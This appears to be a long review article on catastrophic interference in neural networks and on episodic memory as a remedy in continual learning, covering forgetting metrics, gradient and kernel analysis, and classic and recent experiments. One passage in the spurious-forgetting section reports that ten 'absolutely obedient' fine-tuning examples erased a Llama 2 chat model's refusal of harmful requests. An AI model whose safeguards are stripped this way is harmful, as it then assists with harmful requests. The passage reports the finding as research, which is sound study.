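# Catastrophic interference and episodic memory in continual learning systems

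## What catastrophic interference is and what episodic memory is meant to do

Catastrophic interference occurs when training a neural network on new data changes weights that its earlier learning also uses, damaging that learning. Many papers call this process catastrophic forgetting, though strictly, forgetting is the loss of performance measured afterwards. Interference is the central difficulty of continual learning, in which a system learns from a sequence of tasks or experiences without starting again from scratch. One proposed remedy is modeled on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for remembering events. It gives the system an episodic memory, which stores particular experiences separately so that the system can retrieve each one on its own.

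Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a very small language model, with 2 million parameters, on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits of the sum. Each time the model learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The model was big enough for all four, since it retained them all when the experimenters mixed examples of the old tasks into the training for each new one.

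The same thing happens in larger models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion such numbers on a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts. Its score on a separate test of general questions fell by 89%.

### Weights, loss and the order of training

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of its weights, also known as parameters, which are the adjustable numbers just mentioned. Write the whole collection as θ. A loss function L(θ) gives a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on some set of examples. Gradient descent works out which small change to θ would lower that number fastest, makes the change, and repeats:

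θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Parametric learning is learning stored in the weights.

Suppose the network has learned task A and training moves on to task B. Each step now follows the gradient of the loss on B alone, so nothing stops θ from moving to values that work well for B but badly for A. Mixed training, which draws examples of both tasks throughout, follows the gradient of the summed losses and so favors weights that work for both. Some early researchers hoped the difference would be slight, and in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that experiments in 1989 showed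 otherwise, and that the forgetting was so much worse than in people that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called it catastrophic.

The order of training examples alone can cause catastrophic interference. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a network on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the images rotated by a different fixed angle. After one pass through the data, the network's average accuracy was 0.83 when all the examples were shuffled together, but 0.53 when it saw the same examples one version at a time. With five passes, accuracy rose to 0.89 for shuffled training and fell to 0.43 for sequential training.

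Van de Ven and colleagues reject limited capacity as the explanation because of results like these. They are right about most of the experiments in the field, but a network can still forget because it has run out of capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more text than is usual for its size, and it could not then do well on English and Spanish at once. A network that full has to lose something to learn anything new, regardless of the order of the examples.

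### Stability and plasticity

Van de Ven and colleagues define continual learning as incremental learning from a non-stationary stream of data. "Non-stationary" means that the kind of data changes over time, and "incremental" means that new learning should add to the old without overwriting it. In the classical version of the problem, tasks arrive one after another, the learner has little or no access to data from past tasks, and the aim is a low total loss across all tasks so far. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, point out that this version also assumes that learning happens before deployment and is stored in the weights. Systems built around language models now break both assumptions because they can also store information in files and databases while in use.

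A learner needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep the old. Freezing a network's weights, for example, prevents it from forgetting but also stops it from learning. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes how too much plasticity makes a system constantly lose what it has encoded, while too much stability keeps it from encoding new things efficiently.

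Deep networks can also lose plasticity as they train. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) reports that standard networks trained on long sequences of tasks eventually learned new tasks hardly better than shallow networks, as many of their units went dormant or became near-copies of one another. It also describes training methods that preserve plasticity, so the loss is not inevitable. Marek and colleagues doubt that the conflict between stability and plasticity is inevitable either. They think it depends on whether the training objective includes anything that preserves the old behaviour, and on whether the network has spare capacity.

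### Measuring what a network has lost

Most experiments summarise their results from a table of accuracies. After each task, the experimenter tests the network on all of them. R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. An invented example with three tasks:

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
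| After training on task 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Average final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.70. This average alone can't distinguish forgetting old tasks from failing to learn new ones. A network that scores 0 on an old task and 1 on a new one has the same average as a network that scores 1 on the old task and 0 on the new one.

Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced together with the table, compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the network learned it. With T tasks, it is the average of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over every task but the last. Task 1 gives 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30 and task 2 gives 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, so backward transfer is −0.25. A positive value would mean that later training had improved average accuracy on the earlier tasks.

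*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) measures forgetting as the drop from the best accuracy the network had reached on a task before the final round of training to its accuracy after that round. The forgetting of task j is max R(i,j) − R(T,j), with the maximum taken over i < T. Task 1 peaked at 0.90, because training on task 2 happened to help it, so its forgetting is 0.40. Task 2's is 0.20, and the average is 0.30. This differs from backward transfer, which leaves out the accuracy that task 1 gained and then lost. The paper also defines a measure of the opposite failure, intransigence, which is the accuracy on a new task of a reference network trained on all the data together, minus the accuracy of the sequential learner. If the reference network scored 0.95 on task 3, intransigence would be 0.05.

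Average accuracy and backward transfer are more informative together than apart. In the rotated-digit experiment, increasing sequential training from one pass to five lowered average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.43, a seemingly modest drop, but backward transfer fell from −0.08 to −0.40. Adding the losses back in gives the average accuracy just after each task, roughly 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The network had little accuracy to lose after one pass because it had learned the tasks rather poorly, whereas with five passes it learned them well and then lost about half of that accuracy.

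Even a full table records only performance, so a large forgetting score does not by itself show that a network has lost what it learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, then on answering questions about them, then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the original questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. After all the training on the new people, they briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions, and its accuracy on the other half recovered to about 96%. The retraining could not have supplied those answers, so the facts must have survived in the weights while the model lost the ability to produce them when asked. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting.

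### Episodic memory, in psychology and in machines

The term "episodic memory" comes from the psychologist Endel Tulving. At a conference in Pittsburgh in 1971, he heard three papers on "semantic memory", then a new phrase, and thought they were about something different from what psychologists had studied since the 1880s. In a chapter published the next year, he named the older subject episodic memory. Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and the rules for using them. Episodic memory concerns "temporally dated episodes or events, and temporal-spatial relations among these events" (quoted in Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020, *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*). For example, a person uses semantic memory to know that milk boils over, and episodic memory to recall the morning it ruined the stove. Tulving offered the distinction as a convenience, made no strong claim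 at first that the mind contains two separate systems, and later wrote that the idea was not original.

The psychology of episodic and semantic memory only partly carries over to machines. Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* describes Tulving's 1972 account, in which semantic memory contains no record of how its content was acquired. This describes a network's weights fairly well. But Tulving also thought semantic memory was less prone to forgetting than episodic memory, whereas the case for an artificial episodic memory starts from the worry that new training will destroy the general knowledge in the weights.

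*Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that language-model agents need episodic memory, defines it by five properties. An episodic memory lasts, is open to explicit reasoning, forms after a single exposure, concerns one particular occurrence, and keeps the context, such as when and why the event happened. Human working memory has all of these properties except that it does not last. Semantic memory lasts and is open to explicit reasoning but lacks the other three. Much of what machine learning researchers call episodic memory falls short of this definition. For example, the "episodic memory" of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato stores the most recent training examples from each task, and the only context it keeps is which task each example came from.

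### What a system can do with a store

A system can replay stored examples by training on them again alongside new ones. The network usually minimises the sum of its loss on current data and its loss on replayed data. This imitates training on old and new data together, using whatever old data the system has kept. However, replay does not strictly require stored examples. In the four-exercise experiment, Marek and colleagues saved none. Before each new exercise, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the old exercises. Success with generated examples is evidence for replay, but somewhat against the need for an episodic memory.

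Stored examples can also constrain the weight updates without being trained on. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato worried that a network trained repeatedly on a few saved examples would memorise them. Their method trains the network only on the new example and requires that the loss on each earlier task's saved examples does not rise, though it may fall. To check this with little computation, the method computes the gradient g for the new example and the gradient gₖ for the saved examples of each earlier task k. If the inner product ⟨g, gₖ⟩ is zero or more, a small step for the new task should not raise the loss on task k. If it is negative for any task, the method replaces g with the nearest gradient that satisfies the condition for every earlier task. The guarantee depends on the steps being small and the saved examples representing their tasks fairly.

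The remaining use of episodic memory is retrieval, in which the system looks up a relevant experience when it needs one and gives it to the model as input. A language model reads the retrieved text in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and uses it to do the task, which is called in-context learning. Retrieval does not train the model, so old learning in the weights is unchanged. Whether retrieval improves performance depends on whether the system finds the right experience and how well the model uses it.

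### Protection and flexibility

People who recommend episodic memory for AI systems often conflate two claims. The first is that storing experiences protects old learning. This was the original argument for a fast memory system in the brain alongside a slow one. The fast system records new experiences immediately without disturbing the general knowledge in the slow system, and passes them to it gradually. The second claim is that a system can use its experience more flexibly from a store than from its weights, which would matter even if the network never forgot anything.

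In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue for flexibility with a simple example. A language model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer whom Plato taught, but it tends to fail when asked who taught Aristotle. If the same sentence is in its context window, the model can readily answer both questions. The trained model fails because it stored the fact in a form tied to the way the sentence presented it, not because anything was overwritten. With the original sentence in context, the model can reread it for a purpose that nobody had in mind during training. The name "latent learning" comes from old experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze, ignored the food and water, and later went straight to them when they needed them.

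The accuracy table provides evidence about protection, but testing flexibility requires questions that the stored experience answers only by implication. Lampinen and colleagues note that when a retrieved text contains the answer word for word, training on that text might have worked equally well. For systems in use, the useful measure is gain, which is the score with accumulated experience minus the score without it. Gain has to be measured separately from forgetting, because a system can forget nothing without gaining anything, and it can gain a great deal from a notebook while further training ruins its weights.

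### How long an AI system can remember

A language-model system can store what it learns in three places, which differ mainly in how long the information lasts. The context window is the quickest to write to, but its content lasts for one session at most. It also has a fixed maximum length, and how well models use information in a very long window depends on where the information appears. An external store, such as a database of notes or past conversations, lasts from one session to the next. It is easy to write to, and people can read and correct it, but the system must retrieve information from it before each use. Changing the weights takes the most computation, but they keep information indefinitely.

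Hou and colleagues say that recall is the most stable of the three when memories are held in the weights, but this is true only while the weights are not being trained. In the experiment on invented people, 150 training steps were enough to make a well-learned task fail. Memories outside the weights are lost in other ways. Text drops out of a full context window, and an external store fills with stale or low-quality entries that crowd out the useful ones, so an experience can be stored but never retrieved.

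Pink and colleagues describe three processes that move information between these places. Encoding moves material from the context window into the external store, retrieval brings it back, and consolidation gradually trains stored experiences into the weights, where they can contribute to general knowledge and skill. Because consolidation means training on new data again, it risks interfering with what the weights already hold. A system that never consolidates avoids this interference but depends on retrieval for everything it has learned since training.

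## Mathematical analysis: why training on new data changes old answers

In principle, a training step could correct the network's answer to a new example and leave every old answer unchanged. A short calculation shows when that happens.

### The effect of one step

Let L_old be the loss on what the network has already learned, L_new the loss on the new data, and g_old and g_new their gradients at the current weights θ. A step on the new data moves the weights by −ηg_new. Over a small enough move, a smooth function changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient with the move, so

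L_old(θ − ηg_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η g_old·g_new

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step also lowers the old loss, so the network improves on the old data without training on it. If it is negative, the old loss rises, which is why Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method forbids updates with a negative product.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, computed the sum for five language models on four sets of exam-style questions. The old data were the questions each model could already answer, and the new data were the ones it got wrong. The total was negative every time, although large positive and negative contributions partly cancelled out. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of the sets, about half the weights made positive contributions totalling 710, and the other half made negative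 ones totalling −1,242.

The approximation leaves out the second-order term ½η² g_new·Hg_new, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. This term is small, but it matters for well-learned material. If the network is exactly at the minimum of the old loss, g_old is zero, so the first step can increase the old loss only through the curvature that H describes. That step moves the network away from the minimum, so g_old is no longer zero and the first-order term then dominates.

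*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) uses both first- and second-order terms to bound the change that one training step can make to the log-probability of an old answer. The bound is C₁η‖g_new‖ + C₂η²‖g_new‖², where η is the learning rate, g_new is the gradient on the new data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. A low learning rate therefore limits the damage per step, but the damage can still add up over a long run.

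### From losses to answers

The calculation is more informative when it follows the old answer itself. Suppose the network outputs a single number f(x), and the loss on the new example is half the squared error, ½(f(x_new) − y_new)². The gradient of this loss is the error times ∇f(x_new), and the same small-step argument gives

change in f(x_old) ≈ −η K(x_old, x_new) × (f(x_new) − y_new)

where K(x_old, x_new) = ∇f(x_old)·∇f(x_new). Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way, so it measures how similar the inputs are as the network represents them, which may differ from how similar they look to a person. The old answer moves in proportion to this similarity times the new error. It moves even if it was perfectly correct beforehand.

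Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, prove a version of this result for networks that output probabilities, with an extra factor that depends only on the network's current probabilities for the old input. In their example with handwritten digits, a training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other 4s and for images of other digits that resemble it, but hardly changes the probabilities for dissimilar images. Since 4s and 9s look alike, training on both makes the network give extra probability to "9" for an image of a 4.

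Ren and Sutherland extend this reasoning to many training steps by assuming that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. This assumption is most plausible when the weights change little. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that fine-tuning behaves like learning with a neural tangent kernel when a penalty keeps the model close to its pretrained weights.

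### Two items, learned in turn

In a linear model the answer is the dot product of the weights with the input, and K is just the dot product of the two inputs. Take a model with weights (1, 0). On the old input (1, 0) it answers 1, which is correct. Now a new input arrives, (0.8, 0.6), for which the correct answer is 0. The model answers 0.8, so the error is 0.8. Both inputs have length 1, so a step with η = 1 corrects the error completely:

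(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

The new answer is now 0.8 × 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.48 = 0, which is the target, but the old answer has fallen from 1 to 0.36. This drop of 0.64 is the similarity of the inputs, 0.8, times the new error, also 0.8. If the new input had been (0, 1), at right angles to the old one, the correction would have changed only the second weight, and the old answer would still be 1 whatever the new target.

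It looks as though the two items are competing for the same weights, and yet the weights (1, −4/3) give the right answer to both. The model can even find them by correcting the two items alternately:

| Round | Weights after correcting the new item | Old answer at that point | Weights after correcting the old item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.36, −0.48) | 0.36 | (1, −0.48) |
| 2 | (0.59, −0.79) | 0.59 | (1, −0.79) |
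| 3 | (0.74, −0.98) | 0.74 | (1, −0.98) |
| 10 | (0.99, −1.32) | 0.99 | (1, −1.32) |

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.64. So the damage in round 1 came from the order of training and not from any conflict between the items. The model stopped after the new item, at a point that fits it perfectly, when a little more alternation would have led to a point that fits both. (For a network that has run out of capacity, no such point exists.)

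Evron, Moroshko and colleagues work out the general theory in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022). When the model fits a task completely, its weights move by projection to the nearest point that solves the task. When training alternates between two tasks, the squared cosine of the angle between them sets the rate of convergence. The 0.64 in the example is the square of 0.8, the cosine of the angle of about 37 degrees between the inputs.

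Evron and colleagues also find that after a single pass through two tasks, forgetting is zero if the angles between the tasks are all 0 or 90 degrees, and worst in between. In the two-item model, by contrast, more similar inputs always interfere more, because the targets are held at 1 and 0 and the old answer drops by the squared cosine. But the weights that fit both of those items grow without limit as the inputs approach each other. Evron and colleagues' tasks must be jointly solvable by weights of limited size, which rules out near-identical inputs with very different answers. For such tasks, high similarity means a small error on the new task, so the product of similarity and error peaks at intermediate angles.

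Their results for longer sequences support replay mathematically. If the model sees each task only once, some sequences make it forget nearly everything it learned earlier. If the same tasks repeat, in a fixed cycle or at random, forgetting shrinks towards zero whatever the tasks are. The proof assumes that some set of weights solves all the tasks. It also applies to a linear model, whose similarities stay fixed, whereas a deep network's change.

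### Overlap and generalisation

Before its first correction, the model in the example answered 0.8 to an input it had never seen, because that input overlapped with the old one, whose answer was 1. If the right answer had been 0.9, this would have been a good guess, and people would call it generalisation. Because of the same overlap, correcting the answer to the new input also changed the answer to the old one.

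*Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) argues that the internal codes of neural networks involve a trade-off between avoiding interference and generalising. A look-up table stores every item in its own place, so it suffers no interference, but it can't generalise to inputs it doesn't contain. A network that spreads every item over all its units can generalise, but new learning disturbs everything it has stored. French concluded that "you can't have it both ways" and looked for something in between.

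He measured the overlap between two inputs by taking the smaller of the two activities they produce in each hidden unit (the units between input and output), then averaging across the units. For example, the activity patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) overlap by 0.3. His method, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activity of the most active hidden units during training and slightly lowers the rest, so that each item comes to rely on a few units. This is a simple form of pattern separation, which many neuroscientists attribute to the hippocampus.

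French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, taught it a twelfth, and counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the originals. An ordinary network took 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit per item cut this to 81, and sharpening two cut it to 53, but sharpening four gave almost no improvement, at 326. Measured overlap followed a similar pattern. The networks were tiny, and relearning time is an indirect measure of retention, but the experiment did manipulate overlap and change forgetting.

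The 1991 paper predicted a cost to generalisation but did not measure it. Results from a later workshop, which French reported in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, suggested that the trade-off was less strict. In Stephan Lewandowsky's simulations, partial separation by methods like sharpening reduced interference without harming generalisation, but generalisation did suffer when the method stopped the hidden units from responding to overlapping ranges of inputs. Phil Hetherington found that networks with relevant earlier training spontaneously developed less overlapping codes for new items, which nearly eliminated the interference. French reported that forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with a large output error, as the product of similarity and error implies. He also found that sharpening failed on large data sets, because a code that uses only a few units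 has too few distinct patterns to represent all the items.

A network can reduce overlap somewhat with little loss of generalisation, but removing it entirely turns the network into a look-up table. This is a good reason to add a separate episodic memory, which can keep its entries fully apart because the network still does the generalising.

### How old facts disappear and come back

Overlap explains how an old answer gets damaged, but not spurious forgetting, in which the knowledge survives. Zheng and colleagues attributed spurious forgetting to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. In their experiment on invented people, the first 150 steps of new training moved the weights within nearly the same set of directions the model had used to learn question answering, and later steps moved them in different directions. They saw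 a similar pattern with safety training. Ten examples that taught a Llama 2 chat model to be absolutely obedient cut its score for resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case where a model partly recovered old facts without old examples or refresher training. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on facts about 4,000 invented people in two equal groups, A and B. For each attribute, such as birthplace, group A's answers came from one half of the possible values and group B's from the other half. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A's facts fell to 12%, partly recovered as training on the new people alone continued, and then slowly declined.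 When the new answers came from both halves, recall only declined slowly.

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller model, an associative memory that links keys to values. A key represents what a question is about, and the value is the answer. Each key is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ

where μ is the same for all facts and eᵢ is a random direction belonging to fact i alone. The shared part stands for whatever questions of one kind have in common, such as the wording "The hometown of … is". Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so any two keys have a dot product of about α, which was 0.5 in most of the simulations. The model multiplies the key by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h, rescales h to a fixed length (this is the normalisation, which transformers also use), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to score the 32 possible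 answers.

**Collapse.** As in the two-item example, each correction for a new fact moves every old hidden state by similarity times error. Here the similarity is about α for every pair, so all the old states move at the same velocity, −αδ̄, where δ̄ is the average error of the new facts. Such errors usually largely cancel, but at the start of this training the model spreads its predictions over both halves of the answers, while the correct new answers all lie in one half. The errors therefore have a shared component, which moves all the old states towards that half.

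The model then ranks answers from the wrong half above the correct answers for Group A's facts, and accuracy on these facts falls to 17%. The facts' arrangement relative to each other hardly changes. When accuracy is lowest, the correct answer still ranks first within its own half for 93% of them.

**Recovery.** Since normalisation fixes the length of each state, a growing common shift leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. At first that helps the new facts too, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Learning the individual associations is slow. With n new facts, each fact's own error enters its hidden state with a weight of only 1/n, compared with α for whatever the errors have in common. But once the model has learned them, the shift gets in their way, and further training on the new facts shrinks it. The old states lie along the same shared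 direction, so they move back as well. If s is the size of the shift and σ the size of the individual part, then

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_shared − sγ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions, and each γ measures how strongly that part of the state favours the correct new answers over the model's current guesses. The shared term soon drops to about zero. After that, the shift grows while γ_individual is negative and shrinks once it is positive. Without normalisation, the γ_individual term is absent, nothing pulls the shift back, and the collapse is permanent.

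**Erosion** is ordinary interference between individual items. The random parts of the keys are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, so each new fact also pushes each old state slightly in a direction specific to that fact. Nothing reverses these pushes, and they add up for as long as the new facts produce errors. When the model gets one of group A's facts wrong, it gives the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen one.

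Palit and colleagues separated the two kinds of damage by deleting the part of the change in W₁ that acts on the shared direction. When the collapse was at its worst, this deletion raised accuracy on group A from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised accuracy from 55% to 91%, and erosion accounts for the remaining 9-point shortfall.

They also tried replaying 16 of group A's 128 facts throughout the new training. On the facts they never replayed, accuracy at the lowest point rose from 17% to 50%, but final accuracy rose only from 54% to 62%. Replaying a few stored examples can thus keep a body of knowledge accessible. Replay does much less against erosion, which affects each fact separately, so a system that relied on it to prevent erosion would need to store most of the facts it was meant to retain.

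### Testing the explanation in trained transformers

The transformer trained on invented people went through the same three phases, with the same movements of the hidden states. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the old facts' answer scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. This fits the claim that learning the new facts ends the collapse. With fewer new people, the low point came later in the process of learning about them, as it did in the small model.

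A model pretrained on real text is a harder test, because nobody arranged its facts to share a direction. Palit and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and tracked 422 facts, 87% of which it initially recalled correctly. They trained it either on invented people with arbitrary attributes or on real products and their manufacturers. To find the shared shift in the weights, they split the change in each of 112 weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces, each acting along a single direction. The shared shift should dominate the largest piece, so they removed that piece from each matrix's change and tested the model again.

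| New facts | Training step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, piece removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random piece of the same size had no effect, so most of the lost facts were still in the weights. The edit is a poor repair because it also removes much of the new learning, but it does more than return the model to an earlier point in training. With the products, the edited model at step 400 knew 66% of the new facts and 79% of the old ones. The unedited model knew only 72% of the old facts when it reached 66% on the new ones.

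Without the edit, recall of the old facts recovered somewhat after training on invented people but never after training on products. Palit and colleagues think this is because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful for the new facts and training does not reverse the shift. If they are right, training on patterned data, as most real training data is, would keep old knowledge hidden for longer than training on arbitrary facts. But the two sets of facts differed in other ways, and the comparison covers only one model.

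### Predicting what a model will forget

If opposing gradients cause forgetting, they should predict which old answers a model will lose. Yang and colleagues tested this by training each of their five models on the questions it had got wrong. They then compared how much the model forgot in the most and least opposed thirds of the questions that it had answered correctly and whose gradients opposed the new ones. On one test, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters forgot 36% of the most opposed third and 0.9% of the least opposed third. Models forgot more of the most opposed third in all 20 combinations of model and test, although in one of them the difference was only 12.6% against 11.1%.

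Forgetting is clearly concentrated where the formula predicts, but part of the pattern may have another cause. Yang and colleagues ranked questions by the raw dot product, which grows with the size of the old gradient. Questions that a model only just gets right tend to have large gradients, and their answers would be easy to lose in any case.

The dot product of the gradients fails to predict forgetting over whole training runs and more varied data. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned models on dozens of separate tasks and measured forgetting on up to 140,000 passages from their original training data. In a one-billion-parameter model, the dot product had a correlation of only about 0.06 with actual forgetting. Similarity of wording predicted forgetting no better.

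The record of earlier forgetting was a much better predictor. A model that multiplied a fixed vulnerability for each passage by a fixed strength for each task explained more than half of the variation. So some passages are easily forgotten whatever task comes next, and their history may be part of the reason. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a model with 7 billion parameters was later trained on chemistry texts, it forgot least about the instruction examples that its base model had already predicted best.

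The effect of a whole training run can differ from that of a single step, partly because weak effects in the same direction add up. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, describe a model that should answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Training on worked mathematics solutions repeatedly raises the probability of openings such as "To solve this", and each example slightly lowers the probability of the letters. When they left out the training tokens with the largest errors, the model kept more of its general abilities, but the letters' probability fell almost as quickly, because no single update was responsible. They also found that long training changes the similarities themselves, so a dot product measured at the start gradually stops describing the network accurately.

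In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested local analysis by nudging the weights of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and measuring how far each of a set of known facts moved towards being wrong. A first-order model built from these measurements predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But all five of the preregistered predictions about forgetting that they derived from it were wrong. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had checked. They also prove that no amount of local precision would be enough, because two smooth systems can agree exactly within a region, including all their derivatives up to any chosen order, and still differ by any amount in how probable an event is once training leaves that region.

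Local measurements can still identify some facts as safe. Su and Zhang derive an upper limit on the probability that a fact's margin over the best wrong answer falls almost to zero during a training run. The limit applies only if the fact's sensitivity to weight updates changes little during the run compared with the fact's initial margin. It held in all 112 conditions they tested. A simpler version that treated sensitivity as constant covered more facts but failed in 14 conditions, always on facts whose sensitivity had changed too much. The runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps, and the resources needed for the measurements grow with the square of the run's length.

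## Training experiments: how much networks forget, from 1989 to current language models

Psychologists ran the first experiments on catastrophic interference to find out whether neural networks could serve as models of human memory, so they compared what their networks forgot with what people forget in similar tasks.

### Sums, word lists and recognition tests

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units, 24 output units and 2,600 connections. The first training set contained 17 "ones" facts, 1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9. Once the network answered all of these correctly, they switched to training it on 17 "twos" facts. After one pass through the twos, accuracy on the ones had fallen from 100% to 57%, and after two passes it was 30%. By about the tenth pass it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero. Even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1,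 which belonged to both sets, went wrong at first. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the problems together from the start, the same kind of network learned them all.

The way the network represented numbers made interference likely. Each digit activated three of twelve input units, neighbouring digits shared two of those three, and another unit represented addition. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 therefore shared six of their seven active units. Since the two sums have different answers, every correction for 2 + 3 also strongly changed the network's answer to 1 + 3.

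McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment compared a network directly with people. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with extra inputs to indicate which list was being tested. After the amount of second-list training at which people still remembered about half of the first list, the network got almost none of it right and tended to answer with words from the second list. They tried more hidden units, different learning rates, extra training on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough.

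Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found rapid forgetting in another standard memory task, recognition, in which people study items one at a time and later say whether they have seen a given item before. Ratcliff's networks learned to reproduce each item they studied, and a single training step on a new item could considerably impair their memory of well-learned ones. The networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned singly, though the losses were still large.

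Besides forgetting, Ratcliff's networks often got worse at telling studied items from new ones with more training, whereas people get better with more study. One likely reason is that a network trained extensively to reproduce its inputs becomes good at reproducing any input, including new ones. A system with an episodic memory would avoid this problem because it could check whether an item is in the store.

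### Relearning as a test of what survives

A network that gives wrong answers may still retain some of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, tested for this using savings, a measure that compares how fast a learner relearns old material with how fast it learns something new. Hermann Ebbinghaus had used savings to study human memory a century earlier.

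They rebuilt McCloskey and Cohen's network and saw the same collapse. One pass through the twos cut the number of ones facts the network got right from 16 out of 16 to an average of 8.6, and five passes cut it to 2.8. After 40 passes through the twos, they trained the network on the ones again, mixed with threes facts it had never seen. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five.

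The old training was not the main reason for this quick recovery, because the network did about as well on the brand-new threes during those five passes. Over the first 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones. Both sets were equally hard for a network that learned them from scratch, so the first network must have retained some of its earlier training.

Hetherington and Seidenberg gave a neater demonstration with a larger model, which had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words. Training it 20 times on "pint" made it worse at "tint", as expected for words that are spelled alike but pronounced differently. Two more training trials on "tint" then brought the error below its original level. Later experiments found networks that forgot more and showed less savings when retrained, and researchers commonly began to report relearning speed as well as accuracy.

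### Objections to the early tests

Hetherington and Seidenberg mainly objected that the training schedule was unrealistic, because it dropped the ones sums entirely when the twos began. Children's textbooks mix new sums with earlier ones and keep drilling the earlier sums for a while. McCloskey and Cohen had argued that shuffled training is unrealistic too, since nobody meets all the facts of arithmetic at once.

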